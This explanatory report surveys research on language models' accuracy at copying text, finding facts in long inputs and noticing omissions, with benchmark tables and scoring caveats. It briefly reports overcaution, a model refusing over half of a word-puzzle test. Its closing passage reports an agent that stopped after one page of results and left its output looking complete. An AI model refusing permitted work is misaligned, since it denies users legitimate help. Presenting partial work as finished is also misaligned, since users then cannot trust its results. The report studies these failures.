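Blocks of four symbols stay intact 92% of the time when *p* is 2%, and 32% of the time when *p* is 25%. The researchers used only combinations in which more than 30% of the blocks should stay intact, which gave 800 strings for each of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus.

For every model and every block length, accuracy fell as more blocks stayed intact. This is the best evidence that repetition itself causes errors in leading models, since the strings' length never changed. The models copied strings with more switched symbols better, even though such strings are less predictable and contain more information, so the models don't fail because the strings contain too much information.

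The hardest strings to copy were those with few exceptions to a regular pattern. When *p* is 2%, a string of 1,000 symbols has about 20 exceptions, and the copy has to reproduce each one. A model that relies on matching nearby text tends to continue the pattern instead. A ledger could pose the same problem if a supplier charges the same amount every month except one.

### How far these results carry over

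Few business documents look like strings of two symbols. In the five-line ledger, every row has its own invoice number, which gives the model unique text to match. The risk is greater when such text is missing, as in a column of statuses that nearly all read "OK", a DNA sequence or sensor readings that hardly change. It may also increase when someone copies one column of a table without the identifiers beside it. A company with such data should test its own files.

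The tests also don't show how well these models copy when they can reason at length or run a program. Wen and colleagues set Gemini's reasoning to "low" and switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen. They don't state a reasoning setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and they don't mention tools. The prompts asked for only the copied text.

Tools could make a large difference to copying accuracy. When Veitsman and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions, the models wrote programs to solve the tasks until the researchers told them never to generate code. A program that reads the source file directly can copy it exactly. But if the model has to type the data into the program first, it still has to copy the data itself.

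### Constants in program code

Haque and colleagues gave eleven openly available models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers and asked them to write Python code containing every number. Each number had 8 digits before the decimal point and 20 after it. Random numbers like these are hard to copy because the surrounding digits give no clue that a digit is wrong or missing, whereas the surrounding words in a sentence can reveal a wrong or missing word.

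The researchers used two prompts. In the first, they asked for a separate variable for each number, told the model how many variables to declare, and allowed no other output. In the second, they asked for a program that adds up the numbers but prohibited lists and similar structures, so the model again had to write a separate variable for each number. They ran each prompt 100 times on every model at each length, for a total of 6,600 runs.

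A scoring program then searched the output for each number as an exact string of characters. The table combines the results from the two prompts and gives them as percentages.

| Model | 100 numbers: average copied | 100 numbers: complete lists | 300 numbers: average copied | 300 numbers: outputs with none | 500 numbers: average copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.9 | 2.0 | 35.9 |
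| gpt-oss 20B | 99.9 | 99.0 | 52.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.7 | 94.5 | 11.3 | 47.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.4 | 94.5 | 3.7 | 61.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7 | 66.5 | 23.2 | 34.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 44.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 95.5 | 5.1 |
| Code Llama 34B | 36.8 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 53.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 36.4 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 25.0 | 4.8 |
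| CodeGemma 7B | 29.7 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.5 | 0.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 41.5 | 0.5 |

The models produced complete copies in 909 of the 2,200 runs with 100 numbers, and in none of the 4,400 runs with longer lists. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. With 300 numbers, the median output of gpt-oss 20B contained 214 of them, but a quarter of its outputs contained none. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

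The change of format may itself make the task harder. In the first prompt, a comma and some fixed Python notation separate the numbers, and in the second, only a comma does. In the program, a line break and a new variable name separate them. Because the text between the numbers no longer matches the source, the model has to look further back to find its place.

However, some of the results don't look like a copying problem. Models with 123 and 236 billion parameters never completed a list of 100 numbers, while one with 3 billion usually did. For three models, outputs with no correct numbers were less common with lists of 500 than with lists of 300. On lists of 500, the two best models never got beyond 271 and 259 numbers. Haque and colleagues suspect a limit on output length, but they didn't analyse the outputs, so they can't confirm it.

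A small context window would explain much of this. Some models put up to three digits into a token, so the digits of each number take about 10 tokens. Other models use one token per digit, so each number takes 28. The source and the copy together then take about 2,000 or 5,600 tokens for 100 numbers, and about 6,000 or 16,800 for 300.

If the software had a window of about 4,000 tokens, like the Ollama default described earlier, the second group would exceed it even on the shortest lists, and every model would exceed it on the longer ones. This is a conjecture, because the researchers don't report the window size. But because of this possibility, the sharp drop between 100 and 300 numbers can't be treated as a measured limit of the models.

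The scoring counts a rounded number as missing, even if the difference wouldn't matter in practice. It doesn't check the order of the numbers or detect duplicates or invented ones, so some of the 909 "complete" programs could still give a wrong sum. Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the data in a separate file and asking the model only for code that loads it.

### Copying while reasoning

Models also copy a great deal when they reason before answering. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Copy Less, Ground More*, using seven models whose reasoning is visible. The models solved arithmetic word problems that needed 10 to 20 steps, with the relevant facts scattered through 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text.

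The researchers slid a window of *n* tokens along the reasoning and checked whether the same *n* tokens appeared anywhere in the input:

overlap = windows that also occur in the input / all windows in the reasoning

With *n* = 3, some matches are just common phrases. With *n* = 10, nearly all of them must be copied text.

Every model copied more as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5 copied least, but its overlap with three-token windows still rose from 20.0% at 8,000 tokens to 29.7% at 64,000. For Qwen3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. For the longest inputs, more than half the reasoning of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B matched the input text even with ten-token windows.

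Models gave more wrong answers when they copied heavily from the input. When less than 40% of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning overlapped with a 64,000-token input, the model solved 55% to 64% of the problems and reasoned for about 21,000 tokens. As the overlap rose above 40%, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. Accuracy also fell with heavier copying in the other six models, and reasoning got longer in all of them except Claude Opus 4.5.

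In some cases, models used so many tokens on copying that they had none left for an answer. One model, asked for the three most frequent words in a long sequence of made-up words, began listing every word to count them. It produced 16,384 tokens, with an overlap of 97.6%, and didn't find the correct answer. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models got no problems right at the highest levels of overlap, mostly because they reached the token limit.

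These figures don't prove that copying causes wrong answers, because a model that is already going wrong may copy more. Harder problems could also cause both more copying and more wrong answers, although Fang and colleagues report the same pattern among problems with equal numbers of steps. What the model copies also matters. In correct solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the relevant facts and less of the irrelevant text. Five of the other six models also copied more selectively when they answered correctly. The sixth, Claude Opus 4.5, copied too little for the comparison to be informative.

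A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt and learns to raise it. The score was

reward = correct answer (1 or 0) + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

On five tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, this raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average score to 74.8%, compared with 70.2% for training that rewarded only correct answers. The two larger models gained 2.1 and 2.8 points. The 35-billion-parameter model also copied less and used shorter reasoning. On one test, its overlap fell from 35.7% to 27.0%, and its average reasoning length fell from 2,808 to 2,066 tokens.

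Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers rewarded overlap with relevant text but didn't penalise overlap with irrelevant text, the 9-billion-parameter model's average on the long inputs dropped to 61.9%. When they only penalised irrelevant copying, its average on shorter inputs was 72.0%, compared with 78.5% when they rewarded only correct answers. So a model needs to copy some of the input while it reasons, and telling it to copy less could make its answers worse.

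The overlap measure shows how much text a model repeats, but not how accurately. If a model changes one digit of an invoice number in its reasoning, the windows containing that digit don't match the input, so they count as new text. The study therefore can't show how often models miscopy a value while reasoning and then use the wrong value in the answer.

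## Experiments on finding information in long inputs

A model has to find the right invoice before it can copy it. Researchers measure this ability mostly with needle tests, in which they place known items in a long text and ask the model to return them. Because they write the items and decide where they go, a program can score the answers. They can also change the length, the position or the wording while keeping everything else the same.

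### How needle tests developed

Greg Kamradt published the best-known early version of this test, *Needle in a Haystack*, in 2023. The tester hides a single fact in a long text and asks the model for it, then repeats the test with the fact at a different depth. For example, the tester could insert the sentence "The access code for the Harlow Paper account is 7731" a tenth of the way into a collection of essays and ask for the code, then move the sentence to the halfway point and ask again.

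In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues had models answer questions from a set of documents. The models made less use of information in the middle of the input than at the beginning or end. A test that always puts the relevant information near the end would not detect this problem.

A single needle is also easy to find because nothing else in the text looks like it. An induction head that matches "the access code for the Harlow Paper account" finds only one place, however long the essays are. RULER, a set of artificial tests by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), added harder tasks at adjustable lengths and depths. Some require the model to combine information from many parts of the input, and others require it to follow a value from one variable to the next. For example, a text might state that A equals 1250, many pages later that B equals A, and later still that C equals B. To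 list the variables that equal 1250, the model has to find all three statements, even though only the first contains the number.

Questions in such tests often repeat words from the passage that answers them, so a model can answer many of them by matching words. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes most of this overlap. A needle in this style might be "The Corvo Freight depot overlooks the Eiffel Tower", with the question "Which haulage company has premises in Paris?" The two share no words, so the model must use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to connect them.

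The scores from those years are for models that few people still use, but the test designs remain in use. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying the position of the answer is now standard in tests of retrieval, but not in tests of reasoning.

### Eight near-identical requests

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) makes the needles hard to tell apart. Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed the task in 2024, and OpenAI published the version on which developers now report results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of that model, explains how the task works.

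Suppose a long conversation contains eight identically worded requests for a reminder letter to Harlow Paper, each followed by a different letter. Between them are other requests, such as one for a reminder to Brandt Tools or a thank-you note to Harlow Paper. At the end, the user asks for the third reminder letter to Harlow Paper. All eight letters are reminders to Harlow Paper, so the model has to count them to find the right one. If it returns the fourth letter instead, it has made a misretrieval.

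The theory described earlier gives some reason to expect models to succeed at the counting. A C-RASP[pos] program can count the matching requests from the start of the text, much as it can mark the first occurrence of a token. But MRCR tests copying as well as retrieval, because the model then has to reproduce a whole letter, and no such program exists for copying text with repeats.

OpenAI's scoring program compares each answer with the correct text:

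match ratio = 2*M* / *T*

Here *M* is the number of characters in the stretches that match, and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. The ratio ranges from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. An answer scores zero unless it begins with a random code that the question supplies. The reported score is the average over all questions.

This scoring barely penalizes small errors. If the model returns the right 1,000-character letter with one wrong digit, the ratio is 0.999. Even a wrong letter scores above zero, because the reminder letters share some phrases. A model that picked one of the eight letters at random would be right 12.5% of the time but score slightly higher.

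### Following arrows in a graph

GraphWalks, which OpenAI also published, fills the context window with a network. Each node has a meaningless string of letters and digits as its name, and arrows lead from one node to another. A very small network might have these five arrows:

A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, C → E

The test has two kinds of question. In the first, called breadth-first search (BFS), the model must list every node that is a given number of steps from a starting node. For example, the nodes two steps from A are D and E. In the second, the model must list a node's parents, which are the nodes with an arrow pointing to it. The parents of D are B and C.

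The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the listed nodes that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct nodes that the model listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers only D to the first question has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that answers B, C, D and E has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.67.

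The second model may have retrieved everything correctly but interpreted the question differently. Anthropic found that the original instructions didn't make clear whether the answer should include nodes at smaller distances, and that models interpreted them differently. It rewrote the instructions to specify only nodes at exactly the given distance. It also changed the scoring of questions with no correct nodes, such as a request for the parents of A, because the original program gave a model zero for correctly returning an empty list. In the shorter parents problems, Anthropic removed a wrong entry from each of 24 answer keys. Scores from before and after such corrections aren't strictly comparable.

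In MRCR, the model finds one passage and reproduces it at length. In GraphWalks, it has to collect short items from many places, in any order. Leaving out a node lowers the score, so GraphWalks is closer than MRCR to listing every invoice from one supplier. However, its random names are unlike anything in ordinary documents, and breadth-first search (BFS) requires several rounds of searching, each depending on the one before.

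### Current scores

The highest recent MRCR scores appear in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it began releasing in September 2026. The table also includes the scores Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 and other models in February 2026. All scores are percentages on the eight-needle version of the test.

| Model | Published | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
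| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 58.5 | – | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 45.4 | – | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2026 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 |

The test has gone from very hard to nearly solved in a short time. On the shorter inputs, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than picking one of the eight passages at random. On the longest inputs, Astra lost an average of 3.7 points, which would mean it failed about one question in 27 if the loss came entirely from answers that scored zero.

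The two companies label input lengths differently. Anthropic's "256K" covers inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, whereas the shorter range in OpenAI's table starts at 256,000. So the 91.9% for Opus 4.6 and the 100% for Astra come from inputs of different lengths. The two companies' longest ranges are nearly the same.

The settings also differ. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic averaged five trials and allowed Opus 4.6 up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Some of the longest conversations exceeded the customer limit of one million tokens, so Anthropic used an internal setting to run them. On the conversations that fit, the score was within one point of 78.3%. The Gemini figures come from Context Arena, an outside website that runs the test. Google has since released newer models.

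OpenAI's table has no MRCR figures for Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with its current competitors. The sources that discuss the result include no confirmation from outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison was repeating OpenAI's figures and hadn't yet tried the model when he suggested, in a note also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026), that OpenAI may have solved one of the continuing problems of long inputs.

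Scores on GraphWalks are lower. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% on questions asking for a node's parents and 41.2% on breadth-first search (BFS) questions. Half of the problems were about 256,000 tokens long and half about a million. The model scored 95.1% and 61.5% on the shorter half, which implies about 47% and 21% on the longer half.

### A newer model with a lower score

When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7, the MRCR score fell sharply while other scores rose.

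| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles, 128K–256K tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| MRCR, eight needles, 512K–1M tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256K and 1M tokens | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in programs) | 80.8 | 87.6 |

The MRCR and GraphWalks figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card, but those for Opus 4.7 are second-hand. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the 59.2% and the GraphWalks score in a summary of the new model's system card. It also mentions a fall at a million tokens, but gives no figure. A news item, devtake's *Claude Opus 4.7 is here, and the long-context benchmarks got worse*, also reports a sharp drop on MRCR, so the fall is well supported. The exact score at a million tokens, 32.2%, comes only from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a post on a site for programmers.

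Mowshowitz believes that Opus 4.6 did well because it could use a very large thinking budget, the number of tokens a user sets aside for reasoning. Opus 4.7 instead uses adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason on each question and the user chooses only a general level of effort.

The missing budget can't be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking at maximum effort scored 93.0% on the shorter inputs and 76.0% on the longer ones, almost the same as with the fixed budget. Adaptive thinking therefore did little harm to the older model's results. It may still harm those of Opus 4.7 if that model tends to stop reasoning sooner, which Mowshowitz suspects is the reason for its weak results in general.

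A change in how the model divides text into tokens may also have contributed. According to *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page by the software company Morph that cites Anthropic's documentation, the same text takes about 30% more tokens from Opus 4.7 onwards. Some of the longest MRCR conversations were already too long for Opus 4.6's context window, and more would be too long for Opus 4.7's. This might have lowered the score at a million tokens, depending on how Anthropic ran the test. It doesn't explain the fall on the shorter inputs, which would still fit easily.

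Refusals are a third possibility. Mowshowitz quotes Lech Mazur, who runs his own tests of language models and found that Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the questions in a word-puzzle test. A refusal would score zero on MRCR, just like a failed search. Nobody has reported whether the model refused any MRCR questions, and readers can't tell from the published average.

In posts defending the result around the time of the release, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that the company had kept MRCR in the system card for the sake of scientific honesty but was phasing it out. He argued that the test relies on piling up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long inputs, and that GraphWalks better reflects reasoning over them. Cherny was defending his own company's product, but the higher GraphWalks score shows that Opus 4.7 hadn't become worse at everything involving long inputs.

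Whether his criticism holds depends on the user's documents. A programmer who asks about a large body of code may rarely encounter eight passages that fit the same description. But the distractors in MRCR resemble an accounts department's files fairly well, because such passages are common there. A supplier with a standing order, for example, sends nearly the same invoice every month.

A newer version of a model may do worse at the one task a working system depends on, and the launch material may not mention it. On Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, a customer praises the model for the most consistent long-context performance of any the customer's firm had tested. The praise and the MRCR result can both be accurate because they concern different tasks. The only safe way to find out whether the new version does worse at the system's task is to run the same retrieval test on the old and new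 models before switching.

The test has to use the same settings as the system in practical use, and these may not carry over from one model to a later one. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model returns an error if a request sets a thinking budget or tries to switch thinking off. Its default effort is medium, so a company that keeps the default shouldn't expect the score that a developer obtained at maximum effort. Token counts also need checking. If an archive took up 800,000 tokens with Opus 4.6, a 30% increase would bring it to 1,040,000, too many for a window of one million.

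### Position in tests of reasoning

A model may reliably find a fact anywhere in a long input and still do badly when it has to solve a problem placed in the middle. Few tests would detect this. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that wrote *When Copying Is Hard*) examined 11 well-known benchmarks for long inputs. Only *Needle in a Haystack* and RULER make position a main variable. BABILong and LongReason control it in part, and InfiniteBench controls it for some tasks. The other six, including LongBench and SCROLLS, use natural documents and don't control where the relevant passage falls. None of the 11 varies position, surrounding text and length together in a reasoning task.

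The researchers also checked the main results tables that developers published for four recent models, looking for seven families of long-input benchmarks, and found none. Benchmarks for coding and for agents filled 20 of 28 possible places in the same tables. However, the seven families didn't include MRCR or GraphWalks, so these developers may still have published some long-input results.

To see whether position matters, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on school-level maths problems placed in the middle or at the end of prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The rest of each prompt was other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They used 50 problems for each combination. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the longest prompts for the two kinds of maths filler.

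| Model | Worked problems: end | Worked problems: middle | Unsolved problems: end | Unsolved problems: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 92 | 4 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 82 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 76 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 96 | 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
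| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 |

The last four models are newer releases from the developers of four of the first five. Three of them handled the worked problems about equally well in both positions, but all four still lost accuracy among unsolved problems.

Position alone lowered scores much less. When the researchers tested the five older models with unrelated prose as filler, three stayed within four points of their end-position score at every length. At 64,000 tokens, GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 14 points lower in the middle, a difference that could be due to chance, and Qwen scored about 30 points lower. MiMo-v2-Flash, which almost always failed when the filler was other maths problems, solved every problem placed in the middle of the prose.

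The wrong answers help to explain the difference. When the problem to be solved was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the older models' wrong answers in the two maths conditions matched the correct answer to another problem in the prompt. When it was at the end, 22% did, mostly by coincidence, since many such problems have small whole numbers as answers. In the shortest prompts with worked solutions, every wrong answer Qwen gave to a problem in the middle was the answer to the last problem in the filler. Many of these failures therefore look like misretrieval, in which the model gives the correct answer to a different problem from the one it was asked to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, with unsolved problems as filler, they can't fully separate an effect of position from confusion between similar questions.

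The researchers also tried repeating the target problem. With a second copy at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models scored within four points of their normal result for a problem placed at the end. A second copy in the middle helped only some models. It raised Kimi k2.5's score from 40% to 92% but left Qwen's at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, a copy at the end fully restored the scores of only two of the four models they tested. The researchers don't recommend repeating the problem as a remedy, but anyone who writes prompts can easily test whether a request works better after a long document than in the middle of one.

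With 50 problems, a measured score of 50% could be off by about 14 points in either direction. In one condition, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14 points higher on a second set of 50 problems. Six of the 27 comparisons with worked problems showed a statistically significant drop after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. On a second task, multiple-choice science questions, all nine models did worse in the middle of the input, but only Qwen's drop was significant by the same test.

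Length didn't have a steady effect either. Among unsolved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 22% from the middle at 8,000 tokens, 76% at 32,000 and 4% at 64,000. A company that tested only at 32,000 tokens would have greatly overestimated this model. A company also can't assume that performance at an untested length will fall between the results at two tested lengths.

### What a near-perfect needle score leaves untested

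Astra's score of 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens is strong evidence that the model can pick out one of eight similar passages. It is weaker evidence of exact copying, because small errors barely lower the match ratio. If every passage had 1,000 characters, half of the answers could each contain one wrong character and the average would still be 99.95%, which rounds to 100.0%.

MRCR also asks for only one passage at a time, whereas a company is more likely to ask for every unpaid invoice from a supplier. A model that can return any one of eight invoices on request may still leave out two when it has to list them all. The passage MRCR asks for always exists, so separate tests are needed to check whether a model recognises that something is missing, such as when a user asks for a ninth invoice and there are only eight.

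An MRCR request specifies exactly which passage to find. In office work, someone might instead ask for the price the two sides finally agreed on, in a thread where the supplier made three offers and withdrew one. The model has to work out which message contains the final agreement, and that message may not include the word "agreed". A high MRCR score does not show that a model can find a passage that shares no words with the request, which NoLiMa tests, or find the latest value, which the flip-flop task tests.

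An average can also hide a weak spot. If a model failed whenever the passage lay in one particular tenth of the input but succeeded everywhere else, it would still score about 90% on a test that spread the passages evenly. But it would fail every time for a user whose standard contract has the key clause in that part.

Finally, the score measures the model's performance under the developer's test conditions. OpenAI notes that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may give somewhat different output because its instructions and tools differ. The difference can be large for long files because ChatGPT Enterprise relies on search for everything after the first part of a very long document, as described earlier. A company that uses such a product therefore needs to run its needle test through that product.

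## Experiments on omissions and incomplete lists

A needle test measures whether a model can find something that is in the text. Someone checking a payment file for invoices that a model left out has to notice what is absent. In experiments, models have been much worse at detecting omissions than at finding items that are present. They also sometimes stop searching early and return a partial list as if it were complete.

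### Why a gap may be hard to notice

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AbsenceBench* that models overlook omissions because attention has nothing to match where an item is missing. They inferred this from the models' scores, without examining attention weights. For example, when a model compares the five-line ledger with a copy that lacks INV-4431, an attention head can attend to the invoice in the ledger. In the copy, INV-4436 follows INV-4423, and no token marks the gap.

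A gap leaves indirect evidence. When the input holds both texts, each surviving line occurs twice and each missing line once, so a model could in principle find the missing lines by counting. A transformer can also register that a particular word is absent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature (a pattern of activity inside a model) that the word "twitter" suppresses. The word draws attention away from the token that normally triggers the feature, so the feature's activity implies that "twitter" is absent. But this mechanism works for one word, while a completeness check has to cover any line that might be missing. The hypothesis may explain why absences are harder to detect, but it doesn't show that transformers can't detect them.

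### Finding the missing lines

Fu and colleagues gave 14 models an original document and a copy from which they had deleted about 10% of the lines, and asked for the missing lines. They used 4,302 documents of three kinds:

- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines
- number sequences in rising, falling or random order
- code changes from GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to change a program, with 10 to 200 changed lines each

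The two texts together averaged 5,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. The score was F1, and a line counted as found only if the model reproduced it exactly. A model that repeated the whole original would list every missing line, but only 10% of its answer would be correct, so its F1 would be about 18%.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
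| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| o3-mini, with reasoning | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
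| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Mixtral scored perfectly on an ordinary needle test of the same length, but on this task it did worse than it would have by repeating the original.

The researchers also reversed the task. They inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and code changes, at the same rate as the deletions, and asked three of the models to list the extra lines. F1 was about 99.5% on the poems and 86% to 97% on the code. The same models scored an average of 56.9 percentage points lower on omissions. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers told the models that the extra lines were about Harry Potter, so a model could pick them out by subject without comparing the two texts.

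To test their hypothesis about attention, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The hypothesis predicts such a gain, but the markers also make the task easier by showing how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to look up what stood there. Even with markers, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick scored below 50% on code changes, so the lack of a token to attend to can't be the only cause.

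Extra reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. The researchers report a 7.9% gain, which is a relative figure equivalent to about 5 points. The reasoning took an average of 8,000 extra tokens, about three times the length of the original document. The researchers suspect that the models used these tokens to write the document out again, which would expose the check itself to copying errors.

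### Fewer omissions, lower scores

In a further test, Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines at random between zero and one half. On poems and number sequences, the models scored worse when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that heavy deletion removes runs of neighbouring lines, which a model can reproduce in one go, whereas scattered single lines force it to stop and start.

The scoring could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines in a 400-line document but also wrongly reports 5% of the lines that are present as missing. If half the lines are missing, its F1 is 0.86. If 40 are missing, its F1 is 0.71, and if only four are missing, it is 0.24, because about 20 false alarms outnumber the three omissions it finds. The researchers didn't separate the two explanations. Either one is a problem for someone checking a good copy, which will have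 few omissions.

### Results for newer models

AbsenceBench results for recent models are scarce. In June 2026 the benchmark's website, *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) ran part of the test on a slightly newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to see whether AI agents can rebuild a benchmark from a written description. The model scored 44.7% on code changes with one automatically written version of the test and 23.4% with another. This large difference suggests that scores on code changes depend heavily on details of the test program. The original results give another reason to doubt the code scores, since GPT-4o nearly matched the best score on code changes but trailed far behind on poems.

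*Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page on the benchmark-score website Wizwand, lists what appear to be the same runs, with 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. It labels the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures need confirmation. If they are right, a model from 2025 had nearly solved two of the three tasks. The page also lists exact-match scores of 61% and 63%. If these are the share of documents answered completely correctly, more than a third of the answers still contained an error.

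### Instructions not to make things up

Companies often instruct a model to say when a text doesn't contain the answer, to keep it from inventing one. This instruction can make the model miss facts that are in the text. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted made-up facts about the characters into Balzac's novels, which they had shortened to fit each model's context window. The models answered 30 questions about each text. Some asked for a stated fact, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text. A second prompt added the instruction to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the text neither stated nor implied the answer, and ended with "Don't make it up".

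The instruction had the largest effect on GPT-5-mini. Across all text lengths, the share of unanswerable questions that it handled without inventing an answer rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. With a full context window, the share of unanswerable questions handled without an invented answer rose from 73% to 90%, and the share of facts found fell from 89% to 72%.

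Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what share of the questions have an answer. If 90 out of 100 questions were about stated facts and ten were unanswerable, GPT-5-mini with a full window would get about 87 right without the instruction and 74 with it. The two prompts would do equally well if half the questions were unanswerable. This calculation gives both kinds of error the same weight, but an invented invoice may cost a company more than an overlooked one.

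A test that counts only invented facts would miss omissions, because a model that always answered "not mentioned" would get a perfect score. When the fact is present, this error is also hard to notice, because a correct model would give the same answer if the fact were absent.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also compared facts placed together in one paragraph with ten facts scattered through the text in nine patterns, from evenly spread to bunched in the middle. The table gives the percentage of stated facts that each model found when its context window was full. The figures for scattered facts are averages over the nine patterns.

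| Model | One paragraph | One paragraph, with instruction | Scattered | Scattered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 97 | 81 | 81 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89 | 72 | 72 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 67 | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 97 | 98 | 89 |

Three of the four models found clearly fewer facts when the facts were scattered, as the invoices from one supplier usually are. The instruction made little difference to Gemini and Claude whether or not the facts were scattered, so a company has to measure the instruction's effect on the model it uses.

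The results for individual patterns are less reliable. GPT-5-mini found none of the ten facts when they were bunched tightly in the middle, even without the instruction. The researchers' significance test treats these as ten independent failures, but the model answered all the questions in a single response, so one lapse, such as replying "not mentioned" throughout, could account for all ten.

### Stopping after the first page

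In these tests, the model receives the whole text at once. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps by calling software tools, has to fetch the text itself and can miss items by stopping too soon. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) describes an agent that had to find every product that met certain criteria in an online shop and save the results to a file. The shop's tool returned 100 products at a time. None of the first 100 qualified, and the agent stopped as if it had seen the whole catalogue, although the shop had more than 200. It wrote nothing to the file, which would also have been the correct output if no product in the shop had qualified.

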